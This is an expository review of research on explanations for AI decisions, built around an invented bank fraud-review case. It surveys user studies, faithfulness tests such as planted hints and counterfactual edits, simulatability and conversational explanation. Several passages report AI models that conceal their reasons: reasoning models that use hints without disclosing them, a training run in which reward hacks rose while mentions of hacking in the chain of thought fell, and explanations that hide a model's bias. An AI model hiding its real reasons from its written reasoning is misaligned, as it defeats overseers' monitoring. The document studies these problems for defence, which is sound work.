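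Together the experiments support the cost-benefit model, but mazes suit it unusually well. Each maze has one right exit, everyone knows that a path cannot cross a wall, and every wrong explanation visibly broke that rule. In fraud detection, however, an AI can give reasons that are all true for a mistaken flag.

### When people disagree about the answer

A result in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) seems to point the other way. The 200 participants read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options, such as surgeon or professor. All of them saw an AI's suggestion, and about half also saw highlights on the words that had counted most for and against it. The researchers analysed responses to 14 biographies that the AI had got wrong.

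The study measured a biography's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it when they worked without the AI. If a share *a* of people picked the most popular answer, the difficulty was 1 − (*a* − 0.2)/0.8. This is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over the five professions. The biographies ranged from 0.1, where 92% of people picked the most popular answer, to 0.66, where 47% did.

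On the easiest biographies, people who saw highlights accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions than people who did not. This advantage disappeared as difficulty increased, and on the hardest biographies highlights may have made over-reliance worse. The evidence is modest because many of the biographies had similar difficulty scores and a matching trend in accuracy was not statistically significant. Even on the easiest biographies, people with highlights chose the AI's wrong answer more often than people working without the AI.

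Difficulty means different things in the two studies, as Zhang and colleagues point out. A large maze takes more effort than a small one but still has a single clear answer, whereas a hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one but fits several professions. Highlighting a path through a maze saves effort, and anyone can see if the path crosses a wall. But if a reader is unsure whether someone is a physician or a surgeon after reading the whole biography, highlighting some of its words cannot settle the question.

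So the results are compatible if an explanation must both save the analyst real effort and lead to something the analyst can recognise as right or wrong. However, highlights helped on easy biographies but paths did not help in easy mazes, probably because the easy mazes left little over-reliance to reduce. The researchers had kept only those that everyone in a test run solved alone. The AI misled people even on easy biographies, perhaps because a bonus of one penny per correct answer gave them little reason to read carefully. Neither study varied both kinds of difficulty, so this account still needs a direct test.

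An explanation is most likely to help the fraud reviewer when the decisive fact is easy to miss in three pages of account history, and least likely to help when the reviewer has read everything and the purchase could still be either theft or an impulse buy by the customer.

### Sources and evidence from language models

Language models usually give reasons with their answers, and many now add links. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of reasons and links separately. They gave 308 people eight questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from a fictional model that was right half the time. Some answers came with reasons, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. The links led to real, relevant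 and mostly accurate pages.

| What came with the answer | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Written rationale | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Rationale and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, which probably explains why people who saw only the AI's answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Rationales increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, so they mainly persuaded people. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, as an informative explanation should.

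The best display depends on how accurate the model is. In the experiment, people answered 52.6% of questions correctly when they saw sources alone and 51.5% when they saw both rationales and sources. If people followed a better model at the same rates, showing both would lead to more correct answers than sources alone once the model was right more than 57% of the time, because people agree with the AI more often when they see both.

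People opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. Reading the sources may not explain the whole difference, because more careful people may have been more likely to click. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a rationale, adding sources also raised people's average confidence from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale.

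Low checking rates also appeared in a user study of commercial chatbots. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that people clicked on references or hovered over them less than 25% of the time on every platform. They were mostly satisfied anyway, even with a system whose references were less accurate.

Their confidence is often misplaced. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, examined 761,495 citations in answers from ten search-connected models and found that 30.6% distorted the source and 27.1% came from a source unsuited to the subject. Models that represented their sources more faithfully tended to choose less suitable ones. An analyst can catch a distortion by comparing the answer with the cited passage, but recognising an unsuitable source takes knowledge of the field. Kim and colleagues' results come from good sources,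 so they may be too favourable for many real systems.

Analysts can catch some errors without outside material. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, one wrong answer stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the rationale contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not. Only three of the twelve wrong rationales contained contradictions, and the researchers had not added them deliberately, so those questions may have differed in other ways. People still usually accepted the contradictory answers, so a system that detected such contradictions could highlight them for the analyst.

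### Putting the evidence on the screen

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) got people to look at evidence much more often. They asked 208 crowdworkers to judge an AI's verdicts on eight claims, half of them wrong. For each claim, participants could either use the AI's verdict or ask for more research. They could open two documents that the AI had used with one click in the same window. Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. They didn't have to visit another website, and the fact-checking task may also have encouraged them to look more carefully.

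All three groups could open the documents and saw the AI's verdict and certainty score. One group also saw a written rationale for the verdict, another saw a rationale for the AI's level of certainty, and the third saw no rationale. People used correct verdicts 73% of the time and incorrect ones 36% of the time, with no significant difference between the groups. Even so, they rated the rationales as helpful. People with rationales also checked less. In the group without them, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two.

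This suggests that a rationale adds little once people can easily read the evidence, and that it need not make them more gullible. The rationales quoted the documents directly, and some participants noticed when the two did not match. The study cannot show how much the evidence helped, because every group had it. Warren and colleagues had told participants that the documents were reasonably reliable and had removed the names of the sources. Some participants then tried to guess how credible a document was, for example from whether it contained statistics, which is a poor guide.

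*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, gives more reason for caution about adding the AI's own view. Participants used an AI assistant to check facts in AI-written text. Showing them the assistant's explanation, confidence and verdict led to over-reliance, while showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. All of Warren and colleagues' participants saw a verdict, so the over-reliance in the DeepMind study may have come from the verdict rather than the explanation.

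More detailed evidence can also make checking too laborious. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that splits a language model's answer and the underlying scientific papers into separate claims. It marks claims in the answer that the papers do not support and claims in the papers that the answer leaves out. In a study with 26 researchers, people trusted the model less with this interface than with ordinary citations, but they did not edit its text significantly more. Participants liked the idea but found the screen cluttered, and they were short of time. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect on editing. Still, its result fits the maze experiments, where a list of moves contained everything needed to check the answer but did not reduce over-reliance.

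### Looking for a claim that could be false

A designer can test a display by asking, for each claim, whether the analyst could tell if it was false, what material they would need, and how many seconds it would take. Here is the test for four statements about the €1,840 payment, with invented times. A full review without an explanation takes three minutes.

| Statement on the screen | What the reviewer could find false | Material | Time |
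|---|---|---|---|
| "Unfamiliar phone: 40 points" | That the phone is new to the account | Device log | 15 seconds |
| "From the usual phone, this payment would have passed" | Nothing, unless the reviewer can rerun the model | None | – |
| "Four of five similar payments were fraud" | That the five payments resemble this one | Five old records | 2 minutes |
| "Someone changed the account's email address 20 minutes earlier" | That the change happened, or when | Log entry beside the statement | 5 seconds |

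Comparing five old payments takes most of the time the explanation was supposed to save. Checking whether the phone is new is quick but gives little evidence of fraud, because honest customers buy new phones too. The most useful claims are those that would probably be false if the flag were a mistake. The change of email address comes closer to this, but the customer may have made it, so the reviewer might still have to call.

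An analyst may be able to check everything on the screen and still miss what it leaves out. For example, a display might quote only facts that point to fraud, while a note about the customer's travel plans is two pages further down. The system can make some omissions checkable by stating what it searched, for example "no travel notice in the past 30 days", and showing the list of notices next to that statement.

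Designers who know where everything is will probably underestimate how long checking takes. They can plant a false statement in a few displays and time reviewers who have never seen the design. If reviewers working at their normal speed miss the planted error, they will probably miss real ones too.

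## Checking that the explanation is true of the model

An analyst can use the log to confirm that someone changed the account's email address 20 minutes before the €1,840 payment, but not that the model flagged the payment for that reason. An explanation can be correct about the case and sound plausible but still be unfaithful, meaning that it does not describe what produced the output.

The risk that an explanation is untrue of the model is greatest with self-explanations, rationales written by the same language model that gave the answer. The model produces both by predicting text, which doesn't guarantee that the rationale describes how the model computed the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) says self-explanations are unlikely to come from genuine introspection. Language models also invent facts and tell users what they want to hear, so a coherent rationale may have little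 to do with what caused the answer.

### Faithful explanations and useful ones

An explanation can be faithful without being useful, and useful without being faithful. Here are four invented versions of the fraud reviewer's screen:

| | Helps the reviewer decide | Does not help the reviewer decide |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The model flagged the payment because of the change of email address. The screen gives this reason and shows the log entry. | The model added up 212 small signals. The screen lists all 212 weights correctly. |
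| Not faithful | The model reacted to the phone and the hour. A separate language model points to the change of email address, and the customer denies having made it. | The model reacted to the customer's postcode. The rationale blames the amount, so the reviewer spends a minute comparing amounts. |

The separate language model's rationale helps because it contains a true fact that is relevant to fraud. Similarly, the highlighted sentence about Einstein's birthplace lets a reader verify "Ulm" even if the AI learned the answer in training and never used the biography. When an analyst is deciding a single case, it often matters little whether the fact shown also influenced the model's output.

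Whether an explanation is true of the model matters a great deal when people use it to draw conclusions about the model. An auditor who wants to know if postcodes affect the flags needs the real reasons, as do the complaints department and a reviewer deciding how far to trust a flag. The reviewer may doubt a flag because the explanation gives heavy weight to the type of shop, but that doubt is misplaced if the model ignored the shop.

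Even a perfectly faithful explanation is only about the model, and the model may be wrong about the payment.

### Changing an input and running the model again

Suppose the rationale for flagging a payment is that the customer used an unfamiliar phone. A tester can copy the payment's record, replace the phone with the customer's usual one, change nothing else and run the model again. If the fraud score falls from 87% to 20%, the phone mattered as much as the rationale implies. If it falls only to 85%, the rationale is wrong about the model, even if an unfamiliar phone is a plausible reason to suspect fraud.

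The tester should also change inputs that the explanation leaves out. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma about a car. Going straight would kill four men, and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to go straight and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would avoid taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve. Both choices spared the women, although the model's stated principle had nothing to do with sex. The model answered each version only once, so the switch could be chance, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

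Random variation complicates this test. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that a language model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. If a model flags the unaltered payment on only nine runs out of ten, one changed answer is weak evidence that the alteration made the difference. The tester has to run the original and altered payments many times and compare how often the model flags each one. Asking for an explanation can also make a model's answers less accurate, so the tests should use the same instructions as the live system.

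A model's decision may have more than one sufficient reason. If a model flags every payment that comes from an unfamiliar phone or arrives after midnight, a payment made from an unfamiliar phone at two in the morning will still be flagged when only the phone is changed, even though the phone was one of the reasons. Changing each input separately and then both together would reveal this.

Altered cases should also be realistic, because a model's answer about an impossible case is weak evidence of how it handles real ones. When Mayne and colleagues applied an earlier method to records of breast cancer patients, it produced patients whose details were medically inconsistent.

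### Planting a hint

Changing inputs works best when the case is a short list of facts. For longer questions, researchers often ask a model the question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. They keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, since the hint probably caused the switch, and count how many of the rationales mention the hint.

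Turpin, Michael and colleagues popularized this kind of test in 2023, using models that are now obsolete. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied it to reasoning models, which write out a step-by-step "chain of thought" before answering. The researchers found that these models often used a hint without mentioning it.

*Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. How often the models disclosed a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. They mentioned it in 35.5% of cases when it appealed to an earlier answer and in 53.9% when it appealed to someone's opinion. They mentioned it much more often when using it meant breaking a rule, in 77.7% of cases for hints about how the answer would be graded and 79.4% for hints from an unethical source. The researchers had expected the grading hints to be among the least disclosed. Rates also differed between models. DeepSeek's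 R1 disclosed 74.8% of hints, and its newer V3.2-Speciale 89.9%.

Case files often contain material like the hints that models disclosed least. A fraud file may contain a colleague's note that the payment "looks like theft", or the outcome of an earlier review. If the model follows the note but cites only the phone and the hour in its rationale, the reviewer will think two independent judgements agree when there is only one. A bank can test for this by adding such notes to copies of old files.

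A good score on the hint test is weaker evidence than it seems, because it covers only the hints that someone thought to plant. Mayne and colleagues also expect the test to become less informative, because newer models follow hints less often and the tester can count only the cases where a model does.

### Training pressure on written reasoning

Training can make a model's reasoning look cleaner while its behaviour gets worse. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about shortcuts, or reward hacks. These are ways of scoring well without doing the task, such as writing code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem.

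Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the model's written reasoning could affect its score. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scorer, so letting the reasoning affect the score probably caused the drop in mentions.

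If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, and mentioned hacks would have fallen from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the model by how often it mentioned hacks would have thought it was improving.

A bank could unintentionally create the same pressure by training a language model to write rationales that reviewers rate highly. If reviewers dislike rationales that mention postcodes, the model may learn to stop mentioning postcodes while still using them. It is safer to correct the model's use of postcodes without training the rationale.

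Written reasoning may also become less revealing without any such pressure. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts this as models become more capable, partly because they can do more reasoning without writing it down. The evidence is indirect, since the researchers measured two imperfect stand-ins for how much the reasoning reveals.

### Predicting the model's answers on altered cases

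If an explanation describes how a model decides, someone who reads it should be better at predicting what the model will do with a slightly different case. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A reader sees the question, the answer and an altered version of the question, and predicts the model's answer to the altered version.
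3. The reader sees the explanation and predicts again.
4. The model answers the altered question, which shows whether each prediction was right.

Mayne and colleagues give the example of two patients who differ only in age. A model diagnoses heart disease in one but not the other. A faithful explanation of the first answer should mention age, and a reader who knows that age mattered has a better chance of predicting the second.

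They express the benefit as a share of the possible improvement. If *A*₀ is the reader's accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ the accuracy with it, the normalised gain is

(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

For example, a rise from 70% to 79% is 9 of the 30 points available, so the gain is 30%. A negative figure means the explanations misled readers.

The choice of altered cases can distort the result. Mayne and colleagues take an example from earlier work in which a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and gives their weights. If the altered question asks whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, the reader also has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, so the test no longer measures just the explanation. To avoid this, the researchers used real records that differed from the original in at most two details. They drew 7,000 pairs from seven datasets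 on subjects such as diabetes, employees leaving their jobs and moral dilemmas. Five language models acted as readers.

The self-explanations of all 18 models tested improved the predictions, with normalised gains from 11% to 36.5%. The best explanations therefore corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The gain was largest for diabetes (42.8% on average) and smallest for moral dilemmas (6%). Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the models' own answers varied. Even so, a perfect predictor could have achieved a gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, whose explanations achieved 35.6%.

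This is the best evidence so far that self-explanations contain real information about how models behave. It is less clear that the information comes from the model's knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The replacements produced gains of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the originals. So a model with no access to the first model's workings could provide roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, presumably because different models often have similar reasons for the same answer. Mayne and colleagues interpret the remaining 2 to 4 points as a sign of self-knowledge. The difference was consistent across five families of models, one of which does not write out its reasoning before answering.

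The average also doesn't show that some explanations did harm. About 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five readers to the wrong prediction. For the most capable models, the rate was about 7%. In a task about predicting incomes, these failures were more common when the altered case had a different education level or occupation, but not when it had a different race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the relevant facts, and were not hiding social bias. The models had no obvious incentive to hide anything in these tests, so the results may not carry over to situations where they do.

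Explanations also seem to help people predict a model's answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, told participants that a "robot" had answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. They then asked participants to predict its answer to a follow-up question, regardless of what they themselves believed. Explanations improved the predictions of both people and language models. But everyone predicted first without the explanation and then with it, so some of the improvement in people's predictions may have come from considering the question a second time.

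The size of the benefit depended on the reader and on the follow-up questions. Accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points for the weaker of two language models acting as readers and by about 15 for the stronger one, which needed less help. Rationales that a model wrote after answering were about as useful as its step-by-step reasoning. A score for an explanation therefore means little without a description of the readers and the altered questions. A bank should test explanations with its own reviewers and realistic variations on its own payments.

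A reviewer may learn to predict every flag the model raises and still not know which flags are wrong, because predicting the model is a different task from deciding the case.

### Reading the reasoning as a story

Reasoning text reads like a record of someone thinking, with plans, doubts and sudden realisations. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentence in such a text led to a later one.

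The study used the reasoning of two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, on 15 school maths problems. It tested which sentences mattered by deleting one earlier sentence at a time and having the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it depended on the deleted one. Participants then saw a later sentence and four earlier ones, and had to pick the only one it depended on. They also saw how the later sentence would have begun without that earlier sentence.

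The 80 participants all had university degrees and could earn a bonus for doing well. They were right 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, and nobody got more than 48%. Spending longer on a question did not help, nor did a background in science or technology. On half of the 50 questions, most people agreed on an answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time. People did better with DeepSeek-R1 (37.8%) than with Qwen-3 (20.9%, below chance).

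The test is harder than it may sound because the natural choice can be wrong. In one problem, a man called James runs 60-metre sprints, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer was the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model went on to plan its approach and did not restate the length. A more natural choice is the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint, but deleting it changed nothing because the model could still find the length in the problem.

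The experiment therefore shows that people are bad at reconstructing how a model came to write a text. They may still be able to judge whether the text's argument is sound, and checking the arithmetic would still reveal a wrong total. The finding is also compatible with the results on prediction, because a reader can learn which facts influence a model's output without knowing which sentence led to which. The fraud reviewer can use reasoning text as a list of claims to check against the account. It is much riskier to conclude that the email address led the model to write "fraud" just because the text mentions the address right before that word.

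### True statements that leave out the real reason

An explanation can pass some of these tests and still mislead. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, warn that an explanation may match a model's outputs very closely without reflecting the model's biases. In a user study, they showed that such explanations can mislead even subject experts into trusting an untrustworthy model.

In an invented example, a bank's model flags a payment whenever the customer was born abroad, which applies to 100 of 1,000 payments. Of those 100 payments, 95 come from phones set to a foreign language, as do 15 of the other 900. The bank tells its auditors that the model flags payments from phones set to a foreign language. This rule matches the model on 980 of the 1,000 payments, so it looks like an excellent explanation. It would do well in a simulatability test that used ordinary payments, because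 readers could use it to predict nearly all of the model's answers. But if the auditors changed only the country of birth in a few records, the flags would change even though the phone language stayed the same.

People may also draw conclusions from what an explanation leaves out. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) had people review an AI's guesses about occupations from short biographies, such as whether someone was a teacher or a professor. Some participants saw highlights on words relevant to the occupation, and others on words related to gender. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Decision Explanations May Not Improve Human Oversight, Study Finds*, those who saw the occupation-related words highlighted often assumed that the AI was free of gender bias, even though highlights on words like "lecture" cannot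 show that "she" had no effect on the guess.

People were more suspicious of the AI when the highlights were on gendered words, overruling it 4.5 percentage points more often. But those decisions to overrule it were no more accurate, and neither kind of highlight made people more accurate than having no explanation.

Giving people information about fairness directly may work somewhat better than leaving them to infer it from highlighted words. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, found that explanations about fairness slightly improved people's decisions, but did not find that they significantly reduced people's tendency to follow the AI automatically.

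A bank could test the sensitive inputs itself and show reviewers the result, for example "changing the customer's country of birth does not change this flag". The statement would be faithful, but it could reassure reviewers too much, because a model that doesn't use the country of birth can still get much the same information from the phone's language. To find out whether the model treats customers born abroad unfairly, the bank would also have to change the related inputs together and compare how often honest customers in each group get flagged.

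## Conducting the explanation as a conversation

A bank that gives its fraud reviewers a fixed display has to guess which facts they will need. One reviewer may wonder why an unfamiliar phone matters so much. Another may already know that the customer has a new phone and only want to know whether anything else looked wrong. In an explanation dialogue, both can ask. But they have to think of the right questions, and the system may answer fluently even when its answers are false.

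### Why this payment and not that one

The psychologist Denis Hilton argued in 1990 that explaining is a kind of conversation, in which one person resolves a puzzle for another. The puzzle is usually why something happened instead of what the asker expected. In 2019, the computer scientist Tim Miller brought this idea into explainable AI with a review of research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He concluded that people mostly ask why one thing happened rather than another, that they want a few selected causes instead of a complete list, and that a good explainer considers what the other person already believes.

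A reviewer who asks why the model flagged the €1,840 payment might want to know why it passed a €1,900 purchase at the same shop in March but not this one. The amount doesn't explain that, because it was higher in March, but the phone is a good answer if the March purchase came from the customer's usual one. Or the reviewer might want to know why the payment was flagged rather than blocked, and the answer is that the bank blocks payments automatically only when the score is above 95%. A standard feature attribution answers neither question, because its 85 points account for the difference in score between this payment and the average payment, which may not be the comparison the reviewer had in mind.

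In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice described four maxims that people expect each other to follow in conversation. A speaker should give as much information as the listener needs and no more (quantity), say only what they have evidence for (quality), be relevant (relation) and be clear (manner). An AI system breaks the maxim of quantity if it tells a reviewer that the phone is new when the reviewer has just read the device log. Language models are good at relevance and clarity, which a reader can judge at a glance. But the reader can't tell from the wording whether an answer is true, so a dialogue can seem better to an analyst even if its answers are no more accurate.

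Fitting an answer to the listener risks reinforcing what they already believe. In the study *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), participants liked contrastive explanations, but they also favoured explanations that agreed with their existing beliefs. People judging loan decisions wrote comments such as "income matters". *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) likewise warns that people tend to take in the parts of an explanation that match their beliefs. A reviewer who distrusts night-time purchases would probably find an assistant helpful if it always mentioned the hour first, even when the hour had hardly affected the score.

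### Questions and the methods that can answer them

In 2020, Q. Vera Liao and colleagues compiled the XAI question bank, a list of questions that users ask about AI systems. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, took six types of question from it that concern the reasons for an output, and matched them to standard methods. Here they are with examples from fraud review:

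| Type of question | What the reviewer might ask | Method that can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How | How does the hour affect the fraud score in general? | Partial dependence plot, a chart of how the model's average output changes with one input |
| Why | Which details raised this payment's score the most? | Feature attribution, a counterfactual explanation, or the path through a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no tests) |
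| Why not | Why didn't the model pass this payment? | Counterfactual explanation |
| How to be that | What is the smallest change that would make the model pass it? | Counterfactual explanation, or running the model on an edited payment |
| How to still be this | Which changes would leave the flag in place? | Running the model on edited payments, or the path through a decision tree |
| What if | What would the model do if the phone were a known one? | Running the model on an edited payment |

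If the bank's model is not itself a decision tree, a path through a tree describes only an approximation of the model. A language model that answers such questions should run the method each time, not just write a plausible answer. Storing the result of each run next to the answer lets the reviewer check the answer against it.

The question bank also includes questions about the training data and the system's accuracy, which need records and documentation instead of an explanation method. A reviewer might learn more from how often the model has been wrong about this shop than from any of the six types above. It is also useful to ask what happened in similar cases. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), which describes a software toolkit, gives the example of a loan officer who wants to compare an applicant with earlier customers. The ProtoDash algorithm finds customers with similar profiles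 and repayment records.

All six types are about the model, so a dialogue also needs access to the account history to help the reviewer decide about the payment.

### Two exchanges about one payment

In this invented example, a reviewer asks the same three questions of two assistants.

| The reviewer asks | Answer with something to check | Answer that restates confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Why the model flagged this payment but passed the one in March | "The March payment came from the customer's usual phone. This one came from a phone that first logged in at 01:38. See the two log entries." | "This payment shows several strong signs of fraud. The model is 87% confident." |
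| Whether the flag would stand if the customer had simply bought a new phone | "With a known phone, the score would be 38% and the model would pass the payment. But the old phone logged in at 01:55 from another city." | "A new phone is possible, but the overall pattern still points clearly to fraud." |
| What speaks against fraud | "The shop is delivering to the customer's home address, which has not changed since 2021. The search did not cover phone calls to the bank." | "Very little. The high score reflects the strength of the evidence." |

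The checkable answer about the March payment identifies a difference between the two purchases and gives the reviewer the log entries that would expose a mistake. The confident answer doesn't address the March payment. It would fit any flagged payment equally well, which is a good sign that an answer is uninformative.

The checkable answer about a new phone contains one claim about the model (the score of 38%) and one about the account (the login from another city). A stored run would confirm the score. The login probably helps more with the decision, because a customer who has just replaced a phone is unlikely to be using the old one somewhere else. The login is not conclusive, since the customer may have given the old phone to a relative. In the confident answer, the system acknowledges that the customer may have a new phone but dismisses the possibility without adding a fact.

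When the reviewer asks what speaks against fraud, the checkable answer gives evidence against the model's flag and points out missing information that the reviewer can find by looking up recent calls. The confident answer cites the model's score as evidence that the score is right. A reviewer who hears only answers like this learns nothing beyond the original 87%, but may end up more certain than if they had never asked, because they raised three doubts and got a reply to each.

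### A loan study with 306 people

He and colleagues tested whether conversation improves decisions. They recruited 306 participants online, and each judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. The AI judged seven of the ten correctly, and people working alone in a pilot study were correct about 60% of the time. Participants first decided on their own, then saw the AI's answer and could change their decision.

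The five groups, of about 61 people each, differed only in how they could explore the AI's reasons. One group, the recommendation-only condition, saw no explanation. Another had a dashboard with a tab for each of five explanation methods. A third used a chat that offered the same five methods through menus of questions. A fourth used the same chat, which also drew attention to the three details each person had named as most important in their first decision. The last group could type anything to an agent built on GPT-4, which ran the methods and put the results into prose. The researchers had preregistered their hypotheses for the first four groups and added the language-model group later.

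| Interface | Correct final decisions | Final agreement with the AI | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | Kept their own answer when the AI was wrong | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62% | 74% | 35% | 57% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 50% | 29% | 34 min |
| Menu chat | 67% | 89% | 60% | 23% | 52 min |
| Menu chat with the user's own reasons | 64% | 85% | 52% | 26% | 45 min |
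| Language-model chat | 63% | 89% | 48% | 11% | 62 min |

The columns on switching and keeping answers cover only applications on which the person and the AI at first disagreed. All the explanation interfaces made people agree with the AI more and made them worse at keeping a right answer when the AI was wrong. Compared with the group that saw only the AI's answer, the drop, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, was about 0.6 standard deviations for the dashboard, 0.8 for the menu chat and 1.2 for the language-model chat. The menu chat also made people about 0.6 standard deviations better at giving up wrong answers, but the overall test for this result missed the strict threshold the researchers had set because they were testing four hypotheses. The gains and losses largely cancelled out, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

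Most of the harm therefore came with explanations in any form. The menu chat and the dashboard differed by only about 0.1 standard deviations on keeping right answers and 0.2 on accuracy, and neither difference was significant. The language-model chat was clearly worse than the dashboard, by about 0.5 standard deviations on keeping right answers, and took nearly twice as long.

According to the paper's abstract, the conversational interface led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but the tests found no significant difference in either. People with explanations did rate the AI as more understandable and predictable than people without them. He and colleagues also compared the three details each person named as decisive with the AI's ranking of the details. The language-model group's choices matched that ranking significantly less well than those of the other groups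 with explanations, though the interface accounted for only about 5% of the variation in people's ranks.

He and colleagues attribute the over-reliance to the illusion of explanatory depth, a false feeling of understanding that they think fluent conversation strengthens. As evidence, they point out that people who felt they understood the influential details better were less likely to keep a right answer (a correlation of −0.29). However, people whose reasons actually matched the AI's were also less likely to keep a right answer (−0.30). The illusion is a plausible cause, but the study did not test for it directly, because it did not have participants explain the AI and then rate their understanding again.

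Some participants may also have taken the agent's replies as a second opinion, when the agent was drawing on the same prediction and explanations. The language-model group typed 1,946 messages, a little over three per application. About 40% were questions that the interface had suggested. Many of the rest were variations on these, greetings, or requests for the agent's opinion, such as "Do you think the loan application is creditworthy?"

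The AI was wrong about only three applicants, so each person's score for keeping right answers depends on three cases at most. The researchers chose two of the three because the model had made those errors with high confidence, and its explanations for them may have looked unusually convincing. GPT-4 is also far behind current models. A newer agent would probably explain the methods more accurately, but it would also be more fluent, and we can't tell from the experiment whether accuracy or fluency would matter more.

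### Studies that favour conversation

The best-known result in favour of conversation comes from TalkToModel, a system that Dylan Slack and colleagues published in 2023. It translated typed questions into operations on the model being explained and its data, so its answers were computed rather than generated by a language model. Slack and colleagues report that most participants in their evaluation preferred TalkToModel to the alternative and performed better with it.

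Those participants were answering questions about the model, such as which input mattered most. The system's output contained the answer, so making that output easier to get helped. In the loan study, people had to decide when the AI was wrong, which none of the five methods directly showed. Conversation may therefore be a good way for an auditor or a trainee to learn about a model, without making anyone better at judging a single case.

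A trial with security analysts also looks favourable. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, describes a 2023 experiment in which 149 novices worked on security incidents, some with the help of Microsoft's Security Copilot. The assistant made them about 26% faster and 7% more accurate. The survey notes that Microsoft was evaluating its own product and that the trial was not blinded. The assistant also did part of the work, such as summarising incidents, so the gains may not have come from explanations.

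A conversation can also teach people the limits of an explanation. A reviewer who sees that the amount contributed 5 points may conclude that the model would have passed a smaller payment, but a feature attribution cannot establish that. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes a conversational assistant designed to correct such conclusions. In its trial, people in the two groups with a conversational system had to ask at least five questions about each sample applicant. They then answered test questions about new applicants, so the researchers could measure whether they understood the explanation and not just whether they liked it. Requiring questions made the trial a clean test of what the assistant can teach, but a less informative one about people at work, who can ask one question or none.

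### A model that keeps track of what the user understands

In the dialogues described so far, the system mostly waits for questions. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes that the system should take the initiative. In agentic interpretability, a language model learns over several turns what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses this to help the user understand the model itself. The paper compares the model to a good teacher, who succeeds only if the student learns.

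The AI's picture of the user can be implicit, as when a model retains the user's statement that they knew nothing about a subject, or explicit, such as an organised record of what the user has understood and still finds confusing. One of the paper's imagined uses is a chess program that teaches grandmasters ideas no human has discovered. It would work out what a player can almost do alone, then set puzzles just beyond that level. In a bank, an assistant might detect that a reviewer dismisses every flag on a new phone and, without being asked, point out that the model treats a new phone differently when someone has just changed the account's email address.

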